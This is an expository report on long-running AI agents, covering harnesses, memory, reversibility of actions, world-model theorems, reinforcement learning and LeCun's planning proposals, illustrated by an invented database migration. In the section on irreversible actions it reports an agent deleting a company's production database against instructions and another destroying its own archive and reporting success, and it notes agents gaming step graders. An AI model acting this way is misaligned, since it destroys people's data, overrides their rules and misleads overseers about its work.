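# Long-running AI agents: planning, memory and world models

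## What long-running agents are and why their work needs planning

A long-running AI agent is a language model, or some other trained policy, that chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again for hundreds or thousands of steps. A step is one action and the observation that follows it. An agent edits files, runs programs, places orders and directs other agents, so its mistakes change the situation in which it has to act next, whereas a chatbot can give a wrong answer without changing anything else.

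Runs of this kind now last for days. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude had worked largely on its own for 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes four agents that entered a newly generated game world, told only to defeat the dragon at the end of the game. They did so in a little over 27 hours and wrote 2,783 programs. Other long runs consist mostly of waiting. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods.

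Prakash's agent needs few steps but a lot of time, so "long" needs a careful definition. Task length is the number of steps a task needs, regardless of which system attempts it. The time horizon, a common measure for comparing agents, is instead the duration of tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate, such as 50%.

### The agent loop and the harness

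*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, handles a user's request. The software puts the request into a prompt, along with standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call and a note of the folder it is working in. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command that lists the files in the folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message and requests no more tools.

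The model only turns one text into another. The software around it, called the harness, runs the command and handles the control loop, the tools, the memory, retries after a failure and any sub-agents. Bolin calls the harness the agent, while *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reserves "agent" for the policy that picks the next action. The second usage is more convenient because it lets us ask whether a success is due to the policy or the harness.

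Codex sends the model the full history at every call, so the prompt keeps growing. If each step adds about c tokens (the word fragments a language model processes), the nth call carries about cn tokens and the first n calls together carry about cn(n+1)/2, so the total grows with the square of the number of steps. Caching avoids most of the repeated computation because each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. But the history must still fit in the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take into account at once, including its own output. When the history passes a set size, Codex replaces it with a shorter summary and continues from there, a step called compaction.

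Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that divides the work differently. A log records every event of a run, the harness calls the model and passes on its tool requests, and a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) runs the code. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. The engineers also found that parts of a harness can become unnecessary when the model changes. They had added context resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as its context window filled. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets became useless.

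An agent's score on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, depends on both the model and the harness. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra at its "high" reasoning setting scored 54.8% with a standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. At the same setting, it scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls and compacts long histories. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol also gained from retained reasoning and compaction, but its score on the public games rose only from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

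### States, actions and observations

The standard formal model of such an agent is the partially observable Markov decision process. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) starts from this model. The world is in a state s, which the agent cannot fully see. When the agent takes an action a, the world moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives the observation o′ with probability p(o′ | s′). The observation may leave out most of the new state. For example, if a command prints only "done", the agent learns very little about what the command did. The agent's policy π(a | h, g) gives the probability of each action, given the task g and the history h of everything the agent has observed and done so far. A good policy makes the expected sum of rewards over all the steps as large as possible.

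It is the sum that counts, so an action that earns nothing now can still be the right one if it leads to better states. And since the state is hidden, the latest observation is seldom enough to choose by. An ideal agent would boil its history down to a belief b(s), the probability that the world is in state s, and would revise it after every step:

b′(s′) ∝ p(o′ | s′) · Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s), with the sum running over all states s.

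The sum predicts where the action has probably led. The factor in front of it then corrects the prediction using what the agent observed. Nobody could list the possible states of a company's computer systems, let alone assign a probability to each, and language-model agents do not try. As Du (2026) points out in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, they use memory in place of a belief, in the form of notes, summaries and stored records that stand in for the state they cannot see.

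### Long tasks, long contexts and long-term memory

Chen and colleagues distinguish task length, context window and long-term memory, which people often treat as one thing. Task length is a property of the task, and the context window is a property of the model. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, and means that information from one step or session is still available at a much later one. Any of the three can be large while the others are small.

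Some long tasks can be completed with only a short context at each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so twenty disks take just over a million. For each move, the system made separate calls to a language model, gave each call only the information needed for that move, and let the calls vote. It made no errors in more than a million steps. The puzzle suits this method unusually well, since the positions of the disks are the entire state and fit into a line or two of text, and the researchers divided the task into steps themselves.

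The opposite case is a system with a huge context window and no long-term memory. Du imagines a debugging assistant that remembers nothing from earlier sessions. Every Monday it re-reads the same introductory file and retries the repair that crashed the program on Friday. A window ten times as large would not help, because it would still be empty at the start of each session.

An assistant can also use long-term memory in everyday conversations, without any long task. After a user has corrected its date format three times, it may store the fact that this user puts the day first and apply it for years, in conversations of one or two steps each.

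### A weekend migration

This report uses one invented example throughout. A firm has to move its customer records to a new database between Friday evening and Monday morning, and it gives the job to an agent. The agent acts as an orchestrator, dividing the task between two sub-agents and combining their results. One sub-agent copies the records and converts them to the new format. The other adapts the firm's billing and ordering programs to the new database and tests them. The firm sets one rule at the start, which is to leave archived accounts alone. These belong to former customers and sit in the same tables as the active accounts. At the end, the orchestrator must delete the old copies of the records it has moved. There is no backup of them, so nobody can undo the deletion.

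This job is hard because its steps depend on one another, even though hardly any of them is difficult alone. The steps have to be done in the right sequence. Every order record contains a customer number, so the customer records have to reach the new database before the order records do. The second sub-agent cannot test the billing program until some of both have arrived, and the deletion has to wait for the tests. The Minecraft team also had to follow a sequence: tools first, then materials from a second dimension, then an underground stronghold, then the ten crystals that heal the dragon. Dependencies also determine how much work can be done at the same time. In the Fermat run, the platform that members of DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, helped to build tracked which theorem depended on which, so that agents could work on separate parts of the proof in parallel.

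The effects of an action may also appear late. Suppose that on Friday night the first sub-agent reads 3 April as 4 March. The new database accepts the date, and nothing looks wrong until Sunday, when the billing program produces test invoices for the wrong month. By then the same mistake is in every record. An agent that judged each step by its immediate result would have counted this one a success. A planner can catch the mistake early with little extra work, by converting a hundred records and running the billing program on them before converting the rest. Conditions also change while the agent works. Prakash's supplier may raise the price after the agent has placed the order, ask a question or fail to answer at all. In the migration, customers go on changing their addresses all weekend, so Friday's copy is partly out of date by Sunday.

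Late effects would be only a nuisance if an agent could always undo its actions. In classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state that preceded it (*POLAR*, 2026). *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets a stricter standard for exact restoration. The earlier state must be fully recorded, the agent must have the authority to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change in the meantime. An undo that counts as a perfect reversal under the classical definition can still do damage. In the paper's experiments with a small database, removing a table that an agent had created made the database look just as it had before, but also erased a row that another user had since added.

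It is also hard to tell beforehand which actions are safe. Waghmare and Sufi rated how hard it is to undo the effects of 536 tools that agents can call. They put 203 tools above the lowest class, which covers tools that only read, and 115 of those in the highest, where the agent should not count on any recovery. These ratings are drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with the help of an AI system, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 of the other tools as harder to undo.

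*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a harness can cut an agent's context back to any earlier point, but can restore the outside world only in part, depending on what the agent did there. An irreversible action taken early therefore limits every later correction, as *Designing for Doubt* (2026) observes. In the migration, if the orchestrator deletes the old records on Saturday, the correct dates no longer exist when the billing test reveals the error. If it leaves the deletion until last, the first sub-agent can convert the dates again and the firm loses a few hours.

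Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that a programming agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS, despite instructions not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3 Flash was told to archive a single file and then delete everything in the folder. It did so, destroying the archive it had just made, and reported success. Looking one step ahead would have revealed this problem. It is less clear that foresight would have stopped the PocketOS agent, since a rule already forbade the deletion and a planner that ignores its constraints can still plan a forbidden action.

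Finally, the two sub-agents share a database. A bulk copy by one can lock tables that the other needs for its tests. If the second corrects a customer's record by hand and the first then restores an earlier copy of the table, the correction disappears, as the added row did in the experiment. Each agent may act sensibly on what it can see, and their actions can still conflict. The orchestrator can prevent this by deciding which agent may write to each table and when. A team may not need an orchestrator for this, since the four Minecraft agents started without assigned roles and divided the work among themselves. But they also kept shared notes of coordinates and lessons, and some shared record seems harder to do without than an orchestrator.

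### Planning, memory and world models

There are three basic ways to plan. An agent can write out the whole plan before it acts. It can decide step by step, looking at the result of each action before choosing the next. Or it can search, by drawing up several possible continuations, comparing them and following the best. Real systems mix these freely, and an agent could use all three in the migration. The order of the tables is known on Friday, so the agent can put it in a written plan. It can decide how to handle oddly formatted records as it finds them, and it should compare alternatives before the deletion. Chen and colleagues think the right choice depends mainly on how predictable the environment is, though they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested this cleanly.

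However it plans, the agent needs memory to keep track of its progress. Part of the record sits in the context window. The rest has to go into external memory, which the harness keeps outside the window and retrieves from when the agent needs it. Du describes a loop in which the agent reads from memory, acts, and writes back what happened, while the system merges, corrects and discards entries. A bad or missing entry can mislead the agent for many steps. In Du's example, an instruction never to call the production database directly survives the first summary of a long history but is gone by the third. The firm's rule about archived accounts can be lost just as easily, because the firm states it once, on Friday evening, and most of the work gives no occasion to repeat it. A complete log outside the context window, like the one in Anthropic's service, keeps the rule recoverable, but something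 must still prompt the agent to look it up before it deletes anything.

A world model gives an agent foresight by predicting the next state or observation from the current situation and an action. It is a learned version of p(s′ | s, a) or of the corresponding distribution over observations. A sequence of such predictions is called a rollout, and look-ahead means comparing actions by their predicted consequences before taking one. For example, if an agent is considering a command to delete every row in the old customer table, a good world model would predict that the command will also delete the archived accounts. The agent could then narrow the command before running it.

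A world model predicts the consequences of actions, while a policy chooses which actions to take. Zhu explains why this distinction blurs in a language model. Its training text describes what people do and what happens as a result, so learning to predict the next word can teach it something about both choosing actions and predicting their consequences. The policy may therefore contain an implicit world model, which is predictive knowledge without a separate component. A language model can also be used explicitly as a language world model, to predict in text what an environment will return after an action.

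The ARC-AGI-3 games show that the parts of an agent can be hard to separate. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run its own code, the model wrote programs for one maze game with guards and moving patrols. They included a maze solver, a model of the patrols and a routine that checked its predictions against what happened. The programs served as a world model, but a trained model wrote them and they depended on a harness to run.

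There are three views of where the ability to finish long tasks comes from. The first is that it comes from the trained model, which learns to plan and predict consequences without a separate planner. The second is that an agent also needs a separate world model to simulate actions before taking them. The third is that the ability comes mostly from memory and the rest of the harness, the software around the model, and that the same model will finish much longer tasks if this software keeps the right information in its context.

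## The view that a well-trained model needs no separate planner

On this view, training can give a model the kind of competence that an experienced database administrator has. If she took on the firm's migration, she would convert a small batch of records first. She would do so from habit, because earlier migrations had gone wrong without this step, and would hardly need to work through the alternatives. Training adjusts the model's policy until actions that lead to success hundreds of steps later become likely, and the policy's own parameters come to contain the necessary knowledge of consequences. The model may still write out a plan as it reasons, but nothing outside it has to simulate the future.

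In an older version of this view, an agent needs no model of the world at all. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent that keeps sensing and reacting can do without an internal copy. In the stronger version made today, foresight does require predictive knowledge, but a capable policy already contains it. The main support for this version is a theorem that Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models*.

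### What an agent's choices reveal

The theorem assumes a simplified world with finitely many states, where the agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A simple goal is to reach some state or take some action, either at once, at the next step or eventually. A chain of n simple goals, achieved in order, has depth n. An either-or goal offers several chains, and the agent meets it by completing any one of them. For example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer.

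The theorem requires the agent to be competent at every goal up to depth n, but assumes nothing about its design or training. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability V, this agent must achieve it with probability at least (1 − δ)V, where δ is its failure rate. For example, if δ = 0.1 and the best possible agent achieves a goal 40% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 36% of the time.

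The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose that converting a certain kind of record produces a wrong date with probability 0.3, and a researcher wants to estimate this number only by watching the agent. She asks it to convert such a record 100 times in a test copy of the database and get either at most r wrong dates or more than r. The agent's first action commits it to one of these options. It can't influence the results, so its best choice is the more likely option. At r = 10 that is "more than 10", and at r = 50 it is "at most 50". A perfect agent switches at r = 30, the median number of wrong dates, so the researcher can estimate the probability as 30/100. She needs to see only the first action for each r, so the 100 conversions never have to be run. If she repeats this for every state, action and outcome, she has a complete world model.

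An imperfect agent may back the wrong half when the two are almost equally likely, which blurs the switching point. Richens and colleagues prove that an estimate P̂ obtained in this way still satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the error bound is about 0.07 at n = 101 and 0.007 at n = 10,001, so making the goals a hundred times as deep reduces the bound by a factor of ten. The bound is loose for a perfect agent, whose switching point locates P to within roughly 1/n. Deeper goals can also compensate for frequent failure. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best one, still gives an error of at most 0.22 at n = 101 and 0.022 at n = 10,001.

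The bound is too loose to be much use for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand times, the bound at n = 101 and δ = 0 allows an error of about 0.0045, more than four times the event's probability. An agent could treat such an event as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions. This is a serious gap for a weekend migration, because a rare event may well be what ruins it.

The assumption that every state is reachable from every other is just as problematic. The proof relies on the agent returning to the same state for repeated trials, so it does not apply to irreversible actions such as deleting the old records, where foresight matters most.

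### Why the goals must be long and varied

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent pursuing only immediate goals can be optimal even though its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities of outcomes. If two commands can copy a table, the agent has to identify which one works more often, but it will choose the same command whether the success rates are 51% and 50% or 99% and 1%. Only goals with several steps require it to take into account how likely each outcome is. This is one reason the result is relevant to proposals to restrict agents to short-term goals.

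A long horizon is not sufficient either if the agent has only one goal. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much an optimal policy for a single reward reveals about the environment to someone who initially knows nothing about it. With n states and m actions, the answer is n log m bits, exactly enough to specify one action for every state. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a complete model of the same environment needs 1,900 independent probabilities. The theorem therefore applies most directly to an agent that can do many different jobs in the same environment, and much less to one that has learned a single routine.

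Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated world of that size. They trained agents on records of random behaviour and found that those with more training data could handle deeper goals. The average error of the recovered model shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the formula, even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumption about δ. Good average performance therefore seems to be enough to recover the model, at least in a world this small.

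### Randomness, hidden states and partial knowledge

Language-model agents violate two more of the theorem's assumptions, since they choose their actions partly at random and see only part of the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For random agents, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two halves of every bet always gets at least half of the best possible success rate, even though its choices reveal nothing about a world model.

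The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. The goals still refer to the true states, which the agent may be unable to see, so it can achieve a goal without knowing it. The agent also has unlimited time. It needs its knowledge only for its first choice, after which it can act at random until the required trials have happened. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for delay might make the result false. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world. For example, if every state looked the same, learning about the states would not help it.

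Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, avoids this difficulty by using bets about whether the agent would see a particular observation after a given series of actions. He assumes only that the agent has a low average failure rate. Such an agent must get most of the clear-cut bets right, and its memory must distinguish any two histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets. Bets at even odds show only which outcome the agent considers more likely. To recover the probabilities, Nayebi has to vary the odds and find where the agent switches its bet.

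*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result about actions. If two hidden conditions call for different actions in the same visible situation, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have something in memory that tells them apart. In the migration, the old customer table looks the same whether or not the billing tests have passed. The orchestrator should delete the table if they have passed and keep it if they haven't, so it must remember whether they have. But "memory" here means anything computed from the history, including the model's internal activations, the text in its context window or a file that the harness maintains. The result therefore supports people who credit the harness as much as those who credit the model.

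*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) poses a more direct challenge. It proves that if an imperfect agent chooses actions using only the current state and the goal, then for any failure rate below 100%, there is a sufficiently deep goal on which the agent fails more often. This undercuts the most striking reading of the formula, that long enough goals would force even a bad agent to have a nearly perfect model, because the failure rate of such an agent cannot stay fixed as n grows without limit.

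Lu and colleagues conclude that real agents know only parts of their world, and they test one transition at a time. When an agent does well on goals that depend on a single transition, they can bound the error for that transition far more tightly than the older formula does. At depth 100, their bound was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 from the older formula. In a maze of 625 cells, the agent found nearly optimal routes when they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed.

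The procedure in these tests needs the true probability of a transition, or a good estimate of it, to decide whether the transition passes. It therefore cannot reveal what an agent knows about a world whose probabilities nobody has measured. The agents in the experiments also planned with an explicit table of estimated probabilities, so the tests show that the method can find a model the researchers had put there, but not whether a language model has acquired one unaided.

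A useful agent may need only partial knowledge of the world. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent that reliably carries out intentions expressed in words, such as picking up a red block, must have a predictive model of the relevant part of the world. A robot arm can predict what happens when it grasps a block without predicting everything else on the table. The migration agent would likewise need to predict how its conversion commands behave, but not most of what the database software can do.

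### Having a model and using it

Even where the theorem applies, it proves only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. Richens and colleagues state that they have not shown that the agent uses this information to plan. A table listing the right action for every history and every goal would satisfy the theorem, since a researcher could recover the probabilities from its entries, yet looking up an entry involves no prediction. A real network is far too small to be such a table, so it plausibly computes something more like a forecast, but the theorem does not prove this.

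The world model may also be very hard to extract. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, and each requires a series of either-or goals written in a formal language. This is infeasible for an environment as large as a firm's computer systems, and Richens and colleagues leave scalable methods to future work.

The theorem also gives no reason to prefer a single trained policy to an agent with a separate world model, because it covers agents of every design. Richens and colleagues take it as a reason to build explicit models, because if a general agent cannot avoid learning how its world works, one argument for training without a model no longer holds. The remaining claim of the first view is that the policy can use its knowledge well without a separate component. Whether it can depends on what training teaches it.

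### How reinforcement learning trains an agent for long tasks

A language model begins with a great deal of predictive knowledge from text. Reinforcement learning then trains it on the results of its own actions. The agent attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes the actions in good attempts more likely and those in bad attempts less likely. In the simplest version, the parameters move in the direction

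(R − b) · Σ ∇ log π(a | h, g), with the sum running over all steps of the attempt.

R is the reward for the whole attempt, and b is the average reward over many attempts. The term ∇ log π(a | h, g) is the change in the parameters that would most increase the probability of the action taken at that step. If the agent succeeds one time in five, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, then b = 0.2. Training then makes every action in a successful attempt more likely, with weight 0.8, and every action in a failed attempt less likely, with weight 0.2.

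The procedure is attractive because it needs no world model and no judgment about individual steps. It can reinforce the habit of converting a small batch first, even if no one thought to teach it, because attempts that include this step succeed more often. It can also make the agent more accurate at each step, and this too lets the agent finish longer tasks.

The weakness is that R − b is the same for every step. Suppose an attempt at the migration takes 500 steps and fails because of a misread date at step 40. The update then discourages all 500 actions, including the 499 good ones. The good actions recover only because they also appear in successful attempts, and averaging can take a great many attempts to separate them from the mistake. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, or 0.002 bits per step here. If the task is so hard that every attempt fails, R and b are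 both zero and the agent learns nothing.

Chen and colleagues find this pattern throughout the research on long tasks. A single verdict at the end tells researchers less and less as tasks grow, and they respond by producing signals for the individual steps. Working out which steps deserve the credit or blame for a result is known as credit assignment. A standard approach is to train a second model to estimate V(h), the expected final reward given the history so far. The credit for a step is then the change it brings about:

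credit = V(history after the step) − V(history before it).

Each step's credit is the change in expected reward, so if the misread date lowers it from 0.8 to 0.1, that step receives −0.7 and the harmless steps around it receive about zero. The credits for all the steps add up to R − V(h₀), the actual reward minus the second model's initial estimate.

But the second model has to detect the change. If V stays at 0.8 until the billing test on Sunday, the whole penalty falls on that test, the one step that exposed the error. Good credit assignment therefore requires some of the foresight that the training is supposed to produce.

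Trainers can work around this in several ways, each with drawbacks. They can restart the task several times from the same intermediate point and count how often it succeeds. This gives an unbiased estimate of V, but it multiplies the computation required and works only where they can restore that point. They can also reward the agent for passing intermediate checks, such as whether a hundred converted records produce correct invoices. Or they can train a process reward model, which grades each step directly, though an agent trained against such a grader may learn to produce steps that only look like progress. Chen and colleagues also warn that if the step-level signals used in training and evaluation share the same wrong assumptions about what progress looks like, the evaluation will not catch the mistake.

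The observation that follows each action also provides step-level information, and it needs no grader. A run of 500 steps yields one reward but 500 observations. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes training a model to predict the observation that follows each of its actions, using the same parameters that choose the actions. For example, an agent that books flights might enter an invalid date and learn to predict the resulting error message. This training takes place before reinforcement learning. *TAPO* (2026) instead alternates the two, reusing the observations collected during reinforcement learning. Both methods aim to improve the policy's implicit world model rather than build a separate one.

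The results so far support a qualified version of the first view. *From Word to World* (2025) tested language models as simulators of text-based environments and found strong evidence that they can predict what happens next. The robustness of these predictions depended on the environment's complexity and on how much of the relevant behaviour the training data covered. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) gives a less favourable assessment of current agents, rating their knowledge of facts about the world as implicit and partly unreliable, and their models of cause and effect as largely absent. This does not contradict the theorem, because an agent can finish some impressive long tasks without being competent at the broad range of goals that would require an accurate model.

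### Looking inside the network

If a policy contains a world model, researchers might be able to find it by examining the network. The usual method is to train a probe, a small program that predicts some fact about the environment from the network's internal activations. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues recovered the state of an Othello board from a network trained on sequences of moves. Researchers can then alter the activations and check whether the network behaves as if the board had changed. If it does, that is better evidence that the network uses the information than a successful probe alone. Richens and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bush and colleagues as evidence of planning in an agent that was trained without an explicit world model and played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes into place.

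This evidence addresses whether the network uses what it contains, which the theorem leaves open. But the networks were trained on a single game with a small, exactly defined state, and a board position describes only the present, not the effect of a move. A probe is also trained, usually on facts the researcher has chosen, so it can be unclear how much of the model was in the network and how much is in the probe. The theorem's method has the opposite weakness, because it is based only on an agent's choices and can miss knowledge that the agent has but uses badly.

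Behaviour alone can also make an agent seem to plan more than it does. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a grid world in which an agent had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to its goal. It succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the now useless key in 17% of its runs. In another layout with two paths, one of which contained a key, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. An agent that chose purely by predicted consequences would have no reason to favour a useless key. Some of its success with the door may therefore come from a learned habit of collecting keys, and a test in which the key is always needed cannot distinguish that habit from planning.

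## The view that agents need a separate world model to look ahead

One agent may pick up a key because keys have usually been useful, and another because it predicts a locked door ahead. The two do equally well until someone removes the door. People who want agents to have a separate world model think that long tasks depend on such predictions. They would rather build a component to make them than hope that the policy learns to predict and acts on its predictions.

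The best-known proponent of this view is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and the executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop world models. In *World Models*, the slides for a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) contrasts two ways to build an agent. One maps the current state directly to an action, which is how he thinks language-model agents work. The other searches for a sequence of actions that it predicts will complete the task.

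LeCun prefers search partly because a policy needs huge numbers of examples, or massive simulation, before it can do a job. A planner could take on a new job at the first attempt, because knowledge of what actions do is useful for any goal. His other reason is control. In his design, the planner looks for the actions that minimise

C(final state) + Σ G(state), with the sum running over all predicted states.

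C measures how far the predicted final state is from completing the task. G is a guardrail cost that is high for any state that breaks a rule. In the migration, G would be very high for a state with archived accounts missing, and the search would reject any plan predicted to lead there, however well it served the task otherwise. Someone could read and change this term, whereas the rules in a trained policy are mixed with everything else it has learned.

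Yann LeCun told an audience at Brown University that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, according to the university's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He called acting without such predictions "a very bad way to produce an action" and possibly dangerous. Taken literally, his claim about today's agents is wrong. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team examined the reasoning of a fairly small language-model agent working at a command line. When the agent explicitly predicted what would happen next, it was right 69.9% of the time, before any special training in prediction. The theorem by Richens and colleagues also gives a reason to expect such knowledge in a capable policy. LeCun's criticism still applies to how agents use their predictions, since a policy can act without consulting them, while a planner has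 to consult them before every action.

In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, LeCun makes an exception for programming and mathematics. He accepts that language models work well there, because reasoning in those fields is done by manipulating symbols. The 11-day Fermat run is therefore consistent with his view. A database migration fits the exception only partly, because its commands are symbols but their consequences depend on a billing program, on customers and on which data the firm has not backed up.

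### From Dyna to Dreamer

Planning with a model is much older than language models. LeCun traces it to a method of optimal control from 1962. In Richard Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, the agent learns its own model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes Dyna as a single loop of real experience, model learning, planning and acting. The agent learns from each real step and then from imagined ones, so it needs fewer real steps.

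MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by searching with a learned model, without being given the rules. The model predicted what the search needed, such as the reward and the value of a position, rather than reproducing the board or the screen. The Dreamer systems, which appeared between 2020 and 2023, instead train a policy on rollouts generated by a world model, and the policy then acts without searching. A world model can thus be used to choose an agent's next action or to train the agent, and language world models are now used for both.

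These successes came in games and simulated control tasks. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a world model is relatively easy to train for such environments because they have well-defined dynamics and a small, fixed set of actions. The web and a firm's computer system have neither.

### How a world model learns from recorded transitions

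A world model learns from a log of transitions, each of which records the situation, the action and what followed. One transition from a migration might contain the session so far, a command to copy the order table, and an error message from the database because the matching customers have not arrived yet. Trainers can use the same log for a policy, which learns to predict the command from the session so far. The world model learns to predict the reply from the session and the command. Training adjusts its parameters θ to minimise

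−Σ log p_θ(o′ | h, a), with the sum running over all recorded transitions.

The penalty is small if the model gave the actual reply a high probability and large if it did not, so failed commands are as useful for training as successful ones.

Whoever trains a world model has to decide how much of the next state it should predict. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that work in text, reports that models predicting the whole next state of simple, structured environments, such as a simulated household, are about 99% accurate on single steps. A web page can run to thousands of tokens, but a click changes only a few of them, so models of the web often predict just the change. Predicting just the change takes less compute and works about as well for short look-ahead, but the predictions deteriorate fastest as rollouts get longer.

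People who build a separate world model also have to find data to train it. Li and colleagues describe one project, WebWorld, that collected 1.06 million sequences of real interaction with websites. In another, Simia, a language model simulated the user, the agent and the environment, producing more than 90,000 artificial transitions without using a real system. Artificial data of this sort can only be as faithful as the language model that generates it.

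Real logs can mislead a model about dangerous actions. Competent administrators delete old tables after the tests have passed, so most recorded deletions cause no harm. A model trained on these records may learn that deletions are harmless, when they were harmless because the administrators chose safe times for them. LeCun asks for a causal model, one that predicts what an intervention would do. A log of careful people's work doesn't automatically provide one, and it falls furthest short for actions that careful people avoid.

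### Planning with the model

An agent with a world model plans in a loop called model predictive control. The agent proposes several actions, and the model predicts the result of each one, then the results of further actions, up to a set depth. A scoring function rates the outcomes. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence, observes what happens and plans again from the new situation. It discards the rest of the sequence because each real observation replaces a prediction that may have been wrong.

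An exhaustive search soon requires a lot of computation. With 5 possible actions at each of 4 steps, the model has to make 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 predictions to choose a single action. At two seconds each, run one after another, they would take 26 minutes. Repeating the search for each of the 500 steps in a migration would take 390,000 predictions. Looking 8 steps ahead would take 488,280 predictions for every action.

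Planners avoid most of this by trying only some of the sequences. A hundred sequences of 4 actions need at most 400 predictions, and the number grows in proportion to the depth. The agent can also plan at two levels. In LeCun's example of a trip from his office in New York to Paris, the upper level plans to get to the airport and then to Paris, and the lower level works out how to reach the street and find a taxi. In the migration, the upper level could arrange the copying, converting, testing and deletion, and the lower level plan the commands within each.

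In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), the planner first optimises a sequence of abstract actions, which become subgoals for the level below. Planning is divided this way because detailed predictions hold only for a short time. One can predict that a cook making crêpes will mix the batter and then fry it, but not where her hands will be in ten minutes. According to *VJEPA* (2026), the proposal specified no training objective or learning algorithm, and Meta AI acknowledged that several components were still undefined. Researchers have since built hierarchical versions, including one in 2026 that planned better but needed twice as many parameters.

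### Models that predict in a compressed space

For a robot with a camera, predicting the whole next image would be wasteful. A driver needs to know what the other cars will do, but not how each leaf beside the road will move. LeCun's answer is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each observation o into a short list of numbers, z = enc(o), and a predictor estimates the next list from the current one and the action. Training minimises the squared distance

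‖pred(z, a) − enc(o′)‖².

The encoder can leave out whatever is irrelevant or impossible to predict, but it can also leave out everything. If it turns every observation into the same list of numbers, the predictor is always right and the model is useless. Researchers prevent this failure, called collapse, by adding a loss term that forces the lists to vary or by using an encoder already trained on images.

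To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal as a list and looks for actions whose predicted final list is close to the goal's. LeCun's slides describe V-JEPA 2, which learned from a million hours of unlabelled video. *VJEPA*, a separate proposal with a similar name, reports that such video training, followed by a small predictor that takes actions into account, has let robots handle objects without training on the specific task. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the planning performance of earlier JEPA models promising but limited.

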